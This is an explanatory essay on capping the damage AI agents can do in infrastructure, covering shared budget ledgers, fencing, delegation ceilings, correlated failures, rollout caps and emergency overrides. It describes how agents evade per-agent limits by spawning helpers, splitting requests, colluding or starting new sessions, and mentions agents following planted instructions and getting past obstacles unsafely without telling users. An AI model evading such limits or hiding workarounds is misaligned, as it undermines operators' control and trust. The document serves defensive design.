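The guidance contains no numbers, and read literally, it would rule out some of what Google and Microsoft already do. Repairing routers in a network that serves millions of customers is hard to describe as low-risk, and the guidance lists "system resets" among the actions that may need human approval because an error would have serious consequences. But under the guidance, organisations should also classify actions by their likely impact and how easily they can be reversed. By that standard, the same command is low-risk when it restarts one web server out of 400 but not when it restarts all of them. An enforced cap on the number of servers allows an operator to classify the command as low-risk.

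## One limit shared by many agents

A company may run 20 agents and let each one restart five servers at once. Together, they can take down 100 of the 400 web servers, leaving 300 when the load needs 280. With 25 agents restarting servers at the same time, the website would overload even though each agent stayed within its own limit.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates the same gap with spending limits. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day. A price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs. The table gives the average exposure as a multiple of that limit.

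| Agents | Limits on each agent only | One shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.5 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.5 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.5 |

The simulation always includes a moment when all the agents want to buy, so it shows how the total grows with the number of agents but not how often real agents would try to buy at the same time.

### Helpers and small steps

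A single agent can create the same problem. If an agent with a cap of five servers starts ten helpers, each with its own cap of five, the job can take down 55 servers at once. The agent usually decides how many helpers to start, so in effect it sets its own limit.

Agents can also get around a per-request limit by splitting a task into small steps, because the limit doesn't bound the number of requests. In Mohammadi's simulation, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the cap, and the per-agent checks let all of it through. The shared budget let through $459,000 however finely they split the transfer, because it counted the money at risk rather than the number of orders.

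Telling the agents about the total doesn't solve the problem. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) a shared limit of 20 commands and ran each arrangement five times.

| Arrangement | Runs over budget | Commands issued |
|---|---|---|
| No shared control | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Agents can see the running count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
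| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

The teams made about as much progress under the enforced limit as without it. Five runs of one task with one model is a small test, but the earlier race between an agent and a maintenance script shows that any programs can exceed a shared limit if they check the count without reserving from it.

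Heng's first attempt to enforce the limit failed because the software counted something other than the commands the task limited. Teams then issued between 22 and 67 commands. An operator would make the same mistake by limiting the number of restart requests instead of the number of servers restarted.

### A ledger for each resource

The remedy is a shared ledger with one entry for each resource that needs protection, such as the web pool, instead of one for each agent. Every agent, helper and script has to reserve what it needs from that entry before it acts. Adding a twenty-first agent, or restarting one under a new name, then doesn't increase the total allowance. Google's Actus, which enforces a rate limit across all callers, already works partly like this.

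Limits on each agent are still useful, because they stop one faulty agent from using up everything. Mohammadi's design combines the two by checking several budgets for each request. In this example, an agent asks to erase five servers:

| Daily budget | Limit | Spent or reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| This agent | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| The whole job, including helpers | 30 | 27 | **3** |
| The web pool | 50 | 31 | 19 |

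The ledger refuses the request for five erasures because the job has only three left, and it reserves nothing from the other two budgets. If all three budgets had room, it would reserve five from each in a single operation. When the action finishes, the ledger confirms the charge. If the action never starts, the ledger cancels the reservation.

Reserving and confirming took 2.6 microseconds in Mohammadi's test, which kept the ledger in one machine's memory. A real ledger also has to save each change to disk and may have to coordinate several machines. That will take much longer, but the delay hardly matters for a restart that lasts three minutes.

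### When an agent dies holding a reservation

An agent may reserve five servers and then crash. If the ledger never releases the reservation, a few such crashes will block all work on the pool. Releasing reservations after a timeout fixes this, but it can let agents exceed the limit.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explain how workers can overspend a shared budget when the controller wrongly assumes one of them has died. In their example, the budget allows two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes A has died and returns A's allowance to the budget. B uses it to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three. A longer timeout doesn't help, because the controller can't distinguish a payment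 that never happened from one whose confirmation is late.

Their rule is to keep an action charged until someone establishes what happened:

| What the ledger can establish | What happens to the reservation |
|---|---|
| The command was never sent | The units go back |
| The command may have gone out, but the result is unknown | The units stay charged |
| The target confirms the action | The ledger charges the actual amount and returns the rest |
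| The target confirms that the action didn't happen and can't happen later | The units go back |
| Nobody can find out | The ledger writes the units off |

The fourth case depends on fencing. Each reservation carries a generation number. Before the ledger gives a worker's units to another worker, it sets the target to reject commands from the old generation, so a late command from a worker presumed dead fails. Fencing can't cancel a command that the target has already accepted, so fencing alone doesn't justify a refund.

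Zhu and Wang checked the scheme with small formal models and with two programs that they deliberately crashed, but not in a production system. Under the cautious rule, actions with unknown results also count against the budget, so if four of an agent's 20 erasures have unknown results, only 16 are available until someone checks. An operator can reasonably be less strict about restarts, because the software can check whether the server is running and a late restart wastes a few minutes, whereas a late erasure may be permanent.

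### Which agent goes first

If the ledger grants requests in the order they arrive, a busy or faulty agent can use up the budget that the others need. In one of Mohammadi's tests, a rogue group of agents cut the work completed by an innocent group to 48 per cent. Adding a sub-budget of 60 per cent of the total raised that to 89 per cent. In another test, an attacker could move $200,000, down from $459,000, when each agent was limited to 5 per cent of the shared budget. The company's overall limit also held when 40 agents colluded.

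Five per cent of five restart slots is a quarter of a slot, so agents sharing a small cap have to take turns. The operator could keep one slot free for repairs that restore lost capacity and order the other requests by incident severity. The alerting system should set the severity, because an agent that can mark its own request as urgent will tend to do so.

A large request also needs a place in the queue, because an agent that needs all five slots at once may otherwise wait indefinitely while smaller requests take each slot as it becomes free.

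### When the ledger is unreachable

A network fault can cut some agents off from the ledger. If agents on both sides have a record that one unit is left, both may spend it. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can let every side safely spend a shared unit while the sides can't communicate. An agent cut off from the ledger can spend only units that the ledger had already reserved for it.

Units set aside for one agent can't be used by any other. If a daily budget of 100 restarts is split evenly among 20 agents, an agent with a large incident runs out after five, even if the other 95 go unused. A cap of five restarts at once is too small to give each agent even one slot. One compromise is to set aside only part of the budget. For example, with a budget of 50 erasures, each of two data centres could get ten, and the central ledger could keep the other 30. During a network fault, each data centre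 can still use its ten, and the total can't exceed 50. If a company can tolerate a pause, it is simpler to stop all agent changes until the ledger is back.

The same method works when an agent gives work to helpers. *Concordat* (2026) describes software in which the agent also hands over part of its budget, and the software subtracts that amount from what the agent has left. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could hand over minus ten units and end up with ten more than it started with. The next version fixed this.

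### The budget in *Bounded Agents*

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, takes a different approach to delegation. Each resource r gets a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. A calendar entry scores 0.14 in the paper's examples, a shared team document 0.40 and a production database 0.88. Each agent p has a ceiling on the total score it may use up. Its maximal blast radius is the set of resources that it has permission to touch and can still afford:

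BRmax(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − consumed(p)}

R(p) is the set of resources within the agent's permissions. An agent with 0.5 left can change the team document but not the database.

By the paper's monotonicity theorem, when one agent delegates to another, the child's maximal blast radius always lies within its parent's. The child's permissions and ceiling can't exceed the parent's, and its consumed amount can't be lower, so it can't make any change that the parent can't.

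The third step is easy to get wrong because a lower ceiling alone doesn't make the theorem true. If a parent with a ceiling of 1.0 has consumed 0.9, it has 0.1 left. A child with a ceiling of 0.5 that has consumed nothing would have 0.5 left, so it could change the team document when its parent couldn't. Muruaga rules this out by separately requiring every child to start from at least its parent's consumed amount. The child then has 0.5 − 0.9 left, which is less than zero, so it can't change anything.

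The proof holds with that requirement, but an implementation has to apply it continuously. Suppose a child starts when its parent has used 0.2, and the parent then uses another 0.7. If the software copied the figure only once, at the start, the child still counts only 0.2 as used and can again use more than its parent has left.

The requirement can also be stricter than an operator wants. By default, each child's ceiling is 70 per cent of its parent's. A parent that has used 0.7 of its ceiling of 1.0 can still change a calendar entry itself, but it can't delegate that change, because the 0.7 already used counts against the child's ceiling of 0.7 and leaves the child with nothing.

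The theorem doesn't bound the total for several children of the same parent. It compares agents along a single chain, in which each has one parent and at most one child. If a parent with a ceiling of 1.0 has used 0.2 and starts ten children with ceilings of 0.7, each child has 0.5 left. Each can change one team document, for a combined score of 4.0, which is four times the parent's original ceiling, even though every child satisfies the theorem. The parent could have changed only two documents by itself. A single counter shared by all the children would prevent this, but the theorem doesn't require one.

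Starting a new session also gets around the budget, because the system sets budgets when a session begins. Muruaga tested a related attack and reports that the system allows an attacker to read confidential data in one session and send it out in another. A ledger entry for the data itself would carry over between sessions.

The paper's main experiments provide little evidence about the budget. Destructive attacks on a simulated, fully compromised agent succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time with the system in place and 38.6 per cent without it, but Muruaga credits the reduction to a check that compares each action with the user's declared task.

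### When every agent makes the same mistake

Agents that run on the same model and read the same alert don't err independently, so they are more likely to fail together. If 20 agents each err in 1 per cent of incidents, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 err in the same incident is 0.01 to the power of 20, effectively zero. If half of each agent's errors come from a cause that misleads every agent, all 20 will err together in about one incident in 200. If every error has a shared cause, the chance is 1 per cent, however many agents there are.

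The average number of mistaken agents is 0.2 per incident in all of these cases, so an operator who tracks only the average error rate won't see the difference. Review by a second agent is weaker for the same reason, because a reviewer on the same model may miss exactly the errors that the first agent makes.

Mohammadi looked for shared behaviour in public records of 38,452 agent runs. In one set, agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, and on average 84 per cent of them took the same outside action. In another set, the task largely determined which actions the agents took. This is weaker evidence of shared error, because competent agents given the same task should act alike. Newer models may resist planted instructions better than those in the records.

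### The common-shock theorem

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out how much of this risk remains as the number of agents grows. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. In a simple version of their model, the harm that one agent does is

L = M × B + e

B is 1 when a common shock strikes, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the harm that the shock causes through each agent, and e is the harm from the agent's own unrelated errors, which averages μ. The theorem concerns the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of cases. If p is no more than 5 per cent, then as the number of agents grows this figure approaches

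M × p / 0.05 + μ

With M = 1, p = 0.03 and μ = 0.15, the result is 0.75, compared with 0.18 across all cases. The shock occurs in 3 per cent of cases, so it is present in three-fifths of the worst 5 per cent. Unlike unrelated errors, it doesn't average out over a large group of agents. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, which confirms the algebra but doesn't measure how often real agents experience such shocks.

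One of Nagaraj and Lee's examples is a group of agents that write, merge and deploy code using the same model and tools. The common shock is a poisoned software package or a model update that impairs every agent's judgement. Releasing the update to a few agents first reduces the number exposed. In a version of the model for irreversible harm, exposing only half of the agents lowers the worst-case figure from about 0.30 to 0.16, while reviewing actions afterwards doesn't lower it. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from incidents.

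Shared credentials can also let one compromised agent compromise others. If each compromised agent would on average compromise two more, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80 per cent of the agents. Splitting them into eight isolated groups cuts that to about 10 per cent of all agents if the outbreak starts in only one group, but an attacker who gets into all eight can still reach about 80 per cent.

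Using several different models should make shared errors rarer, but it can't prevent those with a cause outside the models, such as a false alert. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents with nothing in common can develop a shared risk if they copy one another more under stress. They describe this increased copying as a conjecture that has not yet been tested in experiments.

The theorem assumes that the shock does its full damage through every agent, which a shared ledger prevents. If the web pool allows 50 erasures a day, a poisoned package can erase at most 50 servers a day, whether it misleads 20 agents or 2,000. This limit holds even if the agents' errors aren't independent.

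The shared limit needs the charge for each action to stay accurate during the shock. In one of Mohammadi's tests, the event that set off the buying also cut the recoverable share of each purchase from 75 to 25 per cent. Real losses then exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs, although the ledger still showed the company within budget. A budget counted in servers has a similar weakness, because losing 50 at the busiest hour does more harm than losing 50 at night. The pool's entry should also include an availability floor that rises with the current load.

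## What limits cost and how to choose the numbers

Someone has to choose the number for each cap, floor or shared ledger. A number that is too strict delays useful work, while one that is too loose can let a mistake reach more machines than the service can lose.

### Patching 2,000 nodes

Suppose a company has to patch 2,000 nodes, and each takes six minutes. With a cap of 20 nodes at a time, the automation works through 100 batches and finishes in ten hours. Now suppose the patch breaks every node it reaches, and the company needs 30 minutes to notice and stop the rollout. Five batches finish in that time, so the company loses 100 nodes.

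| Cap | Time to patch all 2,000 | Nodes exposed to a bad patch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 hours | 25 |
| 20 | 10 hours | 100 |
| 100 | 2 hours | 500 |

The hours and the exposed nodes multiply to 1,000 in every row because the share of nodes exposed equals the stop time divided by the total patching time. For example, 30 minutes is 5 per cent of ten hours, and 100 nodes are 5 per cent of 2,000. Changing the cap therefore only trades speed for safety, while a shorter stop time can improve either one without worsening the other. If the company can stop the patch in 15 minutes instead of 30, it can keep the cap of 20 and expose only 50 nodes, or raise the cap to 40 and finish in five hours with the same 100 exposed.

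A cumulative budget with pauses changes both the total time and the number of nodes exposed. Suppose the cap is 100, but the automation pauses for 30 minutes after every 200 nodes. The work now takes six and a half hours and exposes 200 nodes. A plain cap of 40 exposes the same number and takes only five hours, but if the alerts fail, the automation would go on to break all 2,000. With the budget, the loss stops at 200 even if nobody is watching, provided the automation stays paused until a health check passes and the check detects the fault.

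Stages that grow do much better because they slow the automation only while nobody knows whether the patch works. The company could patch five nodes, then 20, then 100, with a 30-minute wait after each stage, and do the rest 100 at a time. This takes 3.7 hours, and a fault that appears on every node within half an hour breaks only the first five.

| Method | Time to patch all 2,000 | Exposed if the halt comes after 30 minutes | Exposed if it comes after two hours |
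|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20 | 10 hours | 100 | 400 |
| Cap of 100 | 2 hours | 500 | 2,000 |
| Cap of 100, timed pause after every 200 | 6.5 hours | 200 | 600 |
| Stages of 5, 20 and 100, waits of 30 minutes | 3.7 hours | 5 | 325 |
| The same stages, waits of 1, 12 and 2 hours | 17.2 hours | 5 | 25 |

The waits in the last row follow AWS's practice. According to an AWS article quoted by Graphite, a developer tools company, AWS typically waits at least an hour after the first machine, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and at least two to four hours after each later group. AWS also waits for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function.

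Brooker (2022) explains in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* why waiting a fixed time after a change isn't enough. Software mostly fails while it is doing work, so an hour in which nobody uses the patched nodes reveals little. Counting requests can also miss failures, because people use a service differently at different times, and 100 requests at night may not include the kind that fails in the morning.

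### A procedure for setting limits

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives a way to choose a cap:

1. Find how many nodes the service can afford to lose.
2. Measure the stop time.
3. Calculate the cap from those two numbers.
4. Set separate budgets for actions that nobody can undo.
5. Test the limits with deliberate faults.
6. Raise them in steps as the record of success grows.

Suppose the service needs 1,700 of its 2,000 nodes at the busiest hour. If operators reserve 100 of the 300 spare nodes for ordinary failures, a mistake can disable up to 200 nodes without leaving the service short.

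The company should also compare that loss with its error budget, which is the amount of failure its reliability target permits. In a simple model from Google's *Canarying Releases*, sending 5 per cent of traffic to a new version that fails 20 per cent of its requests causes 1 per cent of all requests to fail. A target of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of complete failure in a 30-day month. If 200 broken nodes handling 10 per cent of traffic fail every request for an hour before engineers remove them, that equals six minutes of complete failure, or 14 per cent of the month's allowance. The company could accept one such incident, but not one every week.

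Past incidents are a better guide to stop time than a guess. Tuber and Trumic give a timeline for the Cloudflare cleanup job that ran for 50 minutes. Engineers began looking at the failures after 17 minutes, the team responsible for the faulty system received its page eight minutes later, and finding and stopping the job took another 25. The cap is then:

cap = acceptable loss × time per node / stop time

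With a stop time of 50 minutes, this gives 200 × 6 / 50 = 24 nodes at once, and the patch takes about 8.4 hours. Cutting the stop time to 30 minutes would raise the cap to 40 nodes and shorten every patch by more than three hours. The calculation should use the stop time for a slow response, such as one on a holiday night, because the most harmful incidents take longer than average to stop.

A cap chosen this way suits restarts and patches, but it doesn't protect stored data. Brooker points out that reversing a release can't repair data it has corrupted, lost or leaked. Erasure therefore needs its own cumulative limit, based on how many nodes the company can rebuild in a day rather than how many are spare. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* suggests sorting actions by reversibility and impact, but warns that a very detailed classification is hard to maintain. Two or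 three classes are probably enough to start with.

AWS's *Implement change* recommends deliberately introducing faults, starting outside production, and lists failing to test rollbacks as a common mistake. To test the limits, an operator can request 25 restarts under a cap of 24, send an empty selector, and disconnect the ledger. The operator can then measure how long a halt takes by deploying a harmless patch that only reports failure.

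The test has to make changes the same way the automation does. Cloudflare's engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow to remove an address range, but they hadn't tested the cleanup job making changes by itself.

### How much success justifies a wider limit

An agent that has restarted servers ten times without a mistake may seem ready for more freedom. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate how little those ten successes prove. If an agent fails in a fraction ε of its actions, and the failures are independent, the chance of N clean actions in a row is (1 − ε) to the power N. To claim at 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below ε, an operator needs enough clean actions to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

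N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of clean actions needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by that rate, or 300 for a rate of 1 per cent. Ten clean actions can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent. Taneja and Weber concede that their software, which checks an agent's commands before they run, still uses ten as its default.

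In their design, a single rejected action resets the count to zero. They estimate that an agent that fails exactly 5 per cent of the time would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 clean actions in a row, but such an agent hasn't earned the wider limit. An agent that fails 0.5 per cent of the time would need only about 69. The operator can also decide in advance to tolerate one failure, which raises the number of actions needed to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate from 299 to 473.

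The failure count is only as reliable as the checks used to find failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging drug safety, uses the same approximation and includes a question about how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. If nobody checks whether a restarted database lost recent changes, 300 restarts counted as clean may include several bad ones.

Human review distorts the record too, because the only actions that go ahead are ones an engineer has checked and approved. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that such a record measures the failure rate with a reviewer, while the operator needs the rate without one, and they offer no way to convert between them. Counting each rejected proposal as a failure helps only if the reviewer is paying attention. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) uses the rate of human corrections to widen or narrow an agent's freedom, and warns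 that a low rate may mean the reviewer has stopped looking closely. An operator can test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

An agent that rarely fails will still fail if it acts often enough. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, 1,000 unattended actions will produce five failures on average and have a 99.3 per cent chance of producing at least one. The blast-radius limit has to keep the damage from those failures tolerable.

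A larger cap also requires more evidence, roughly in proportion to its size. Suppose an agent has shown a failure rate below 1 per cent with a cap of five servers, and the operator raises the cap to 20. At the same failure rate, each action could now do four times as much damage on average. To keep the expected damage the same, the operator would need to show that the rate is below 0.25 per cent, which takes about 1,200 actions without a failure. Even then, 1,200 restarts of five servers can't reveal a problem that appears only when 20 restart together, so it is safer to raise the cap in several steps. The operator should start a new record when the agent gets a new model or a new tool.

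Some operators already tie an agent's freedom to evidence of its reliability. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. The agents can read data and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but a person approves every job submission. Resubmitting a job after a repair might become automatic once agents have a record of doing it reliably without correction. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may ask for more authority but must not judge the evidence or raise the limit on its own authority.

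For some actions, no record of past success, however long, justifies lifting the limit. Taneja and Weber put 13 of their 33 classes of action in this group, including destructive commands and changes to access rights, because past success doesn't make a deleted database recoverable.

### When going slowly is more dangerous

A strict limit is risky during an attack on unpatched machines, because nodes stay exposed while they wait for the patch. Suppose attackers break into one node for every 1,000 node-hours unpatched, and the patch has a 2 per cent chance of being bad. With a cap of 20, the average node waits five hours, so the 2,000 nodes spend a total of 10,000 hours unpatched and the company expects to lose ten of them to attackers. A bad patch would break 100 nodes, so at a 2 per cent chance the expected loss from the patch is two nodes.

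| Cap | Expected loss to attackers | Expected loss to a bad patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 45 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

With the attack rate and the 2 per cent figure invented for this example, the best single cap is about 45. If a break-in does ten times as much harm as a broken node, the best cap rises to about 140. The growing stages do better than any of these caps, with a total of about 5.4, if faults appear within half an hour. An urgent patch therefore justifies shortening the waits, but seldom skipping the first few nodes.

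Engineers in a hurry can also use a fast route that they haven't tested for the case at hand. In Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, that route was a kill switch built to disable misbehaving rules quickly.

Revoking a stolen credential leaves even less room for a gradual approach. Disabling it on 5 per cent of the servers leaves the intruder with access to the rest and may alert them. But revoking it everywhere cuts off every legitimate program that uses it. The operator can prepare by listing which programs use each credential and building a fast way to issue replacements. During an attack, it is usually better to revoke the credential immediately and accept a short outage. A limit that counts servers should not block this, but a person should make the decision if the affected programs include something like a payment system.

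A failing region also calls for a large action, because its users stay cut off until their traffic moves. The useful limit is the spare capacity of the nodes that receive the traffic. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 nodes are in the failing region. If all the nodes were running at 65 per cent of capacity, the other 1,400 can take the whole load at 93 per cent. If they were running at 75 per cent, the same move would push the remaining nodes to 107 per cent and could bring them down too. The operator would then have to move only part of the traffic, turn some users away, or add servers first.

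AWS avoids changing several availability zones in a region at the same time, which is sensible for ordinary releases. During a regional failure, a similar rule for regions could stop engineers from adding servers in several healthy regions at once, so it should exempt actions that only add capacity.

Stopping partway can also be harmful. If a circuit breaker halts the patch after 1,000 nodes, half the fleet runs the old version and half the new. This is harmless if the two work together, but the new version may write records that the old one can't read. The company can avoid this by releasing the change in two steps. The first version reads both formats but still writes the old one. The second writes the new format and is released only after every node has the first. Before choosing long waits, an operator should test whether the service can run on mixed versions for the whole rollout, which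 takes about 17 hours in the staged schedule with the longest waits.

Cloudflare's cleanup job left a similar mixture of simple and complicated repairs. Some customers' address ranges were only offline, which they could restore from the dashboard. Others had also lost the settings that connected their addresses to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those settings back to every machine. The last ranges returned more than four hours after the halt. An estimate of acceptable loss should therefore include the time needed to repair the most complicated cases.

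### Emergency overrides

Because of these exceptions, someone must be able to exceed a limit. Engineers call this emergency access "break glass", after the glass over a fire alarm. If too few people can use it, it may fail when the company needs it. Before its 2025 outages, Cloudflare gave emergency access to only a handful of people, with limited tools. It has since extended that access to more engineers.

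An override should raise the cap and leave the rest of the check running. For example, the engineer in charge of an incident might raise the cap from 20 to 100 for one named patch for two hours. The availability floor, the dry run and the log would still apply. The override should expire automatically, because people forget to restore a limit after a long incident.

A second engineer should normally confirm the override, ideally one who isn't responsible for the blocked change. If nobody answers within a few minutes, the first engineer could go ahead alone while the system alerts a manager. An agent may request an override and give its reasons, but its credentials must not allow it to grant one.

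Routine use of the override undermines the limit. In the patching example, a cap of 20 exposes 100 nodes and an override to 100 exposes 500. If engineers use the override for one patch in ten, the average exposure is 140 nodes. If they use it for half, the average is 300, and the company still has the delays of the slow process but gets much less protection. AWS lists skipping tests through manual emergency procedures as a common mistake.

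Operators should count overrides and review each one. If the same kind of work needs an override every week, the normal limit is probably wrong for that work, and it is better to change it openly than to let everyone bypass it.

### Objections

Engineers who work within these limits often complain, with reason, that the limits block maintenance. A slow rollout also delays the releases after it. Google strongly advises testing only one release at a time on part of a live service, because overlapping trials make it harder to tell which change caused a fault. If a change takes 17.2 hours to reach all 2,000 nodes, the company can finish only one a day. If it takes 3.7 hours, the company can finish six. A company that releases software 20 times a day needs much shorter waits and has to accept that it will miss more of the faults that take longer to appear.

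The benefit can still be large. According to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimated that trying releases on a small share of traffic first can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is a rough guide, since the figure is old and comes from an article promoting a tool for this kind of release. If a limit blocks work because there are no spare nodes, renting 20 extra nodes for a day may cost less than the delay or the risk.

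Another objection is that limits shift work to tired approvers. GuardedAct sent 35 per cent of its proposed repairs to a person. At that rate, an agent that proposed 500 repairs a day would create 175 requests, and an engineer who spent two minutes on each would need almost six hours. Most people would start approving requests without checking them long before that. Loosening GuardedAct's threshold reduced the requests but increased the harm.

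Taneja and Weber's measurements suggest that operators can remove most approval requests while keeping those for dangerous actions. They had an agent install 53 add-ons, and their software interrupted it 170 times, or 3.2 times per add-on. Allowing ordinary commands to run unattended would have removed 145 of those interruptions. The other 25 involved actions such as running code straight from the internet. They tested one model in a temporary environment, so the proportion may differ in production. A cap can reduce the number of approval requests further because it can make the agent's excess requests wait without asking anyone.

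The hardest objection to answer is that the systems that enforce limits can also fail. Cloudflare's cleanup job was part of its programme to prevent outages. In AWS's 2025 outage, automation meant to protect customers from failing machines removed working ones. Checks can slow down, too. Taneja and Weber's software usually takes about 68 milliseconds per command, but in a bulk test its growing log slowed it from about 67 checks a second to fewer than 20 over the first 15,000 checks.

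Simple limits are less likely to fail in surprising ways. Google recommends the simplest model that meets a service's needs, because teams with complicated models can keep adjusting them endlessly for no real benefit. It also warns that operators may disable or ignore a check that raises too many false alarms. A cap that compares two whole numbers is easy to test and repair. Operators should release changes to the limit as gradually as any other change, and give engineers a way to make changes that still works if the gateway is down.

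A limit that wrongly blocks an agent stops work, which someone tends to notice, whereas without a limit the first sign of trouble may be an outage. Cloudflare drew this conclusion after an accident, and planned a circuit breaker to stop address changes that happen too fast or affect too many customers.

### Should agents be the first to respond?

The drawbacks of limits matter most in an emergency, when a company wants a quick repair and knows least about what is wrong. Two engineers published opposing views on this within a day of each other in August 2026.

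In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should answer every alert first and be able to page a person. Companies set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore weak signals such as a gradual 3 per cent rise in response time. Agents could investigate thousands of these signals, close the false alarms, and repair what they can through existing automation or by proposing a code change for an engineer to accept or reject. People would see only problems that are new to the agent, with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

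Salesforce reports that automated ranking and execution of repairs cut response time by about 70 to 80 per cent for its most common incidents. But its agents prepare repairs that a person can start with one click, so this isn't evidence for removing people from the process. Google has also saved time with tools that only give engineers information.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents to handle many incidents well but worries about the rare one they can't. In Hochstein's scenario, agents in difficulty try a repair that makes things worse and then try more repairs, whereas Tane assumes they would page a person. When people join, they have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have done since, possibly while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein adds that better models may become harder to predict, and points to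 a security incident in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would.

The disagreement is about whether an agent can recognise when a problem is beyond its ability. The tests by Jha and colleagues support Hochstein on this point, because many agents got past an obstacle unsafely without telling the user. But the tasks were small, and nobody has published a fair comparison of agents and engineers in large, unfamiliar outages.

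Tane's practical advice is more cautious than the argument. Tane suggests that a team pick its noisiest alert, give an agent read access, and compare the agent's conclusions with the team's own for two weeks. If the alert fires ten times a day and the agent never misses anything, the 140 results rule out an error rate above about 2 per cent for that alert. But an alert that everyone dismisses without reading mostly raises false alarms, so these results are little help in judging how the agent would handle a real crisis.

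A cumulative budget makes Hochstein's scenario less dangerous without relying on the agent's judgement. Suppose an agent tries one repair every three minutes and a person joins after an hour. Without a limit, that person may have to untangle 20 changes. If the gateway allows three changes per incident, then blocks the agent and pages an engineer, the engineer has only three changes to examine and doesn't have to compete with the agent for control.

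Three changes can still be too many if the first one destroys the evidence of what went wrong. The gateway could page someone after the first failed repair instead, but that would wake engineers more often, which is the problem Tane wants to solve.
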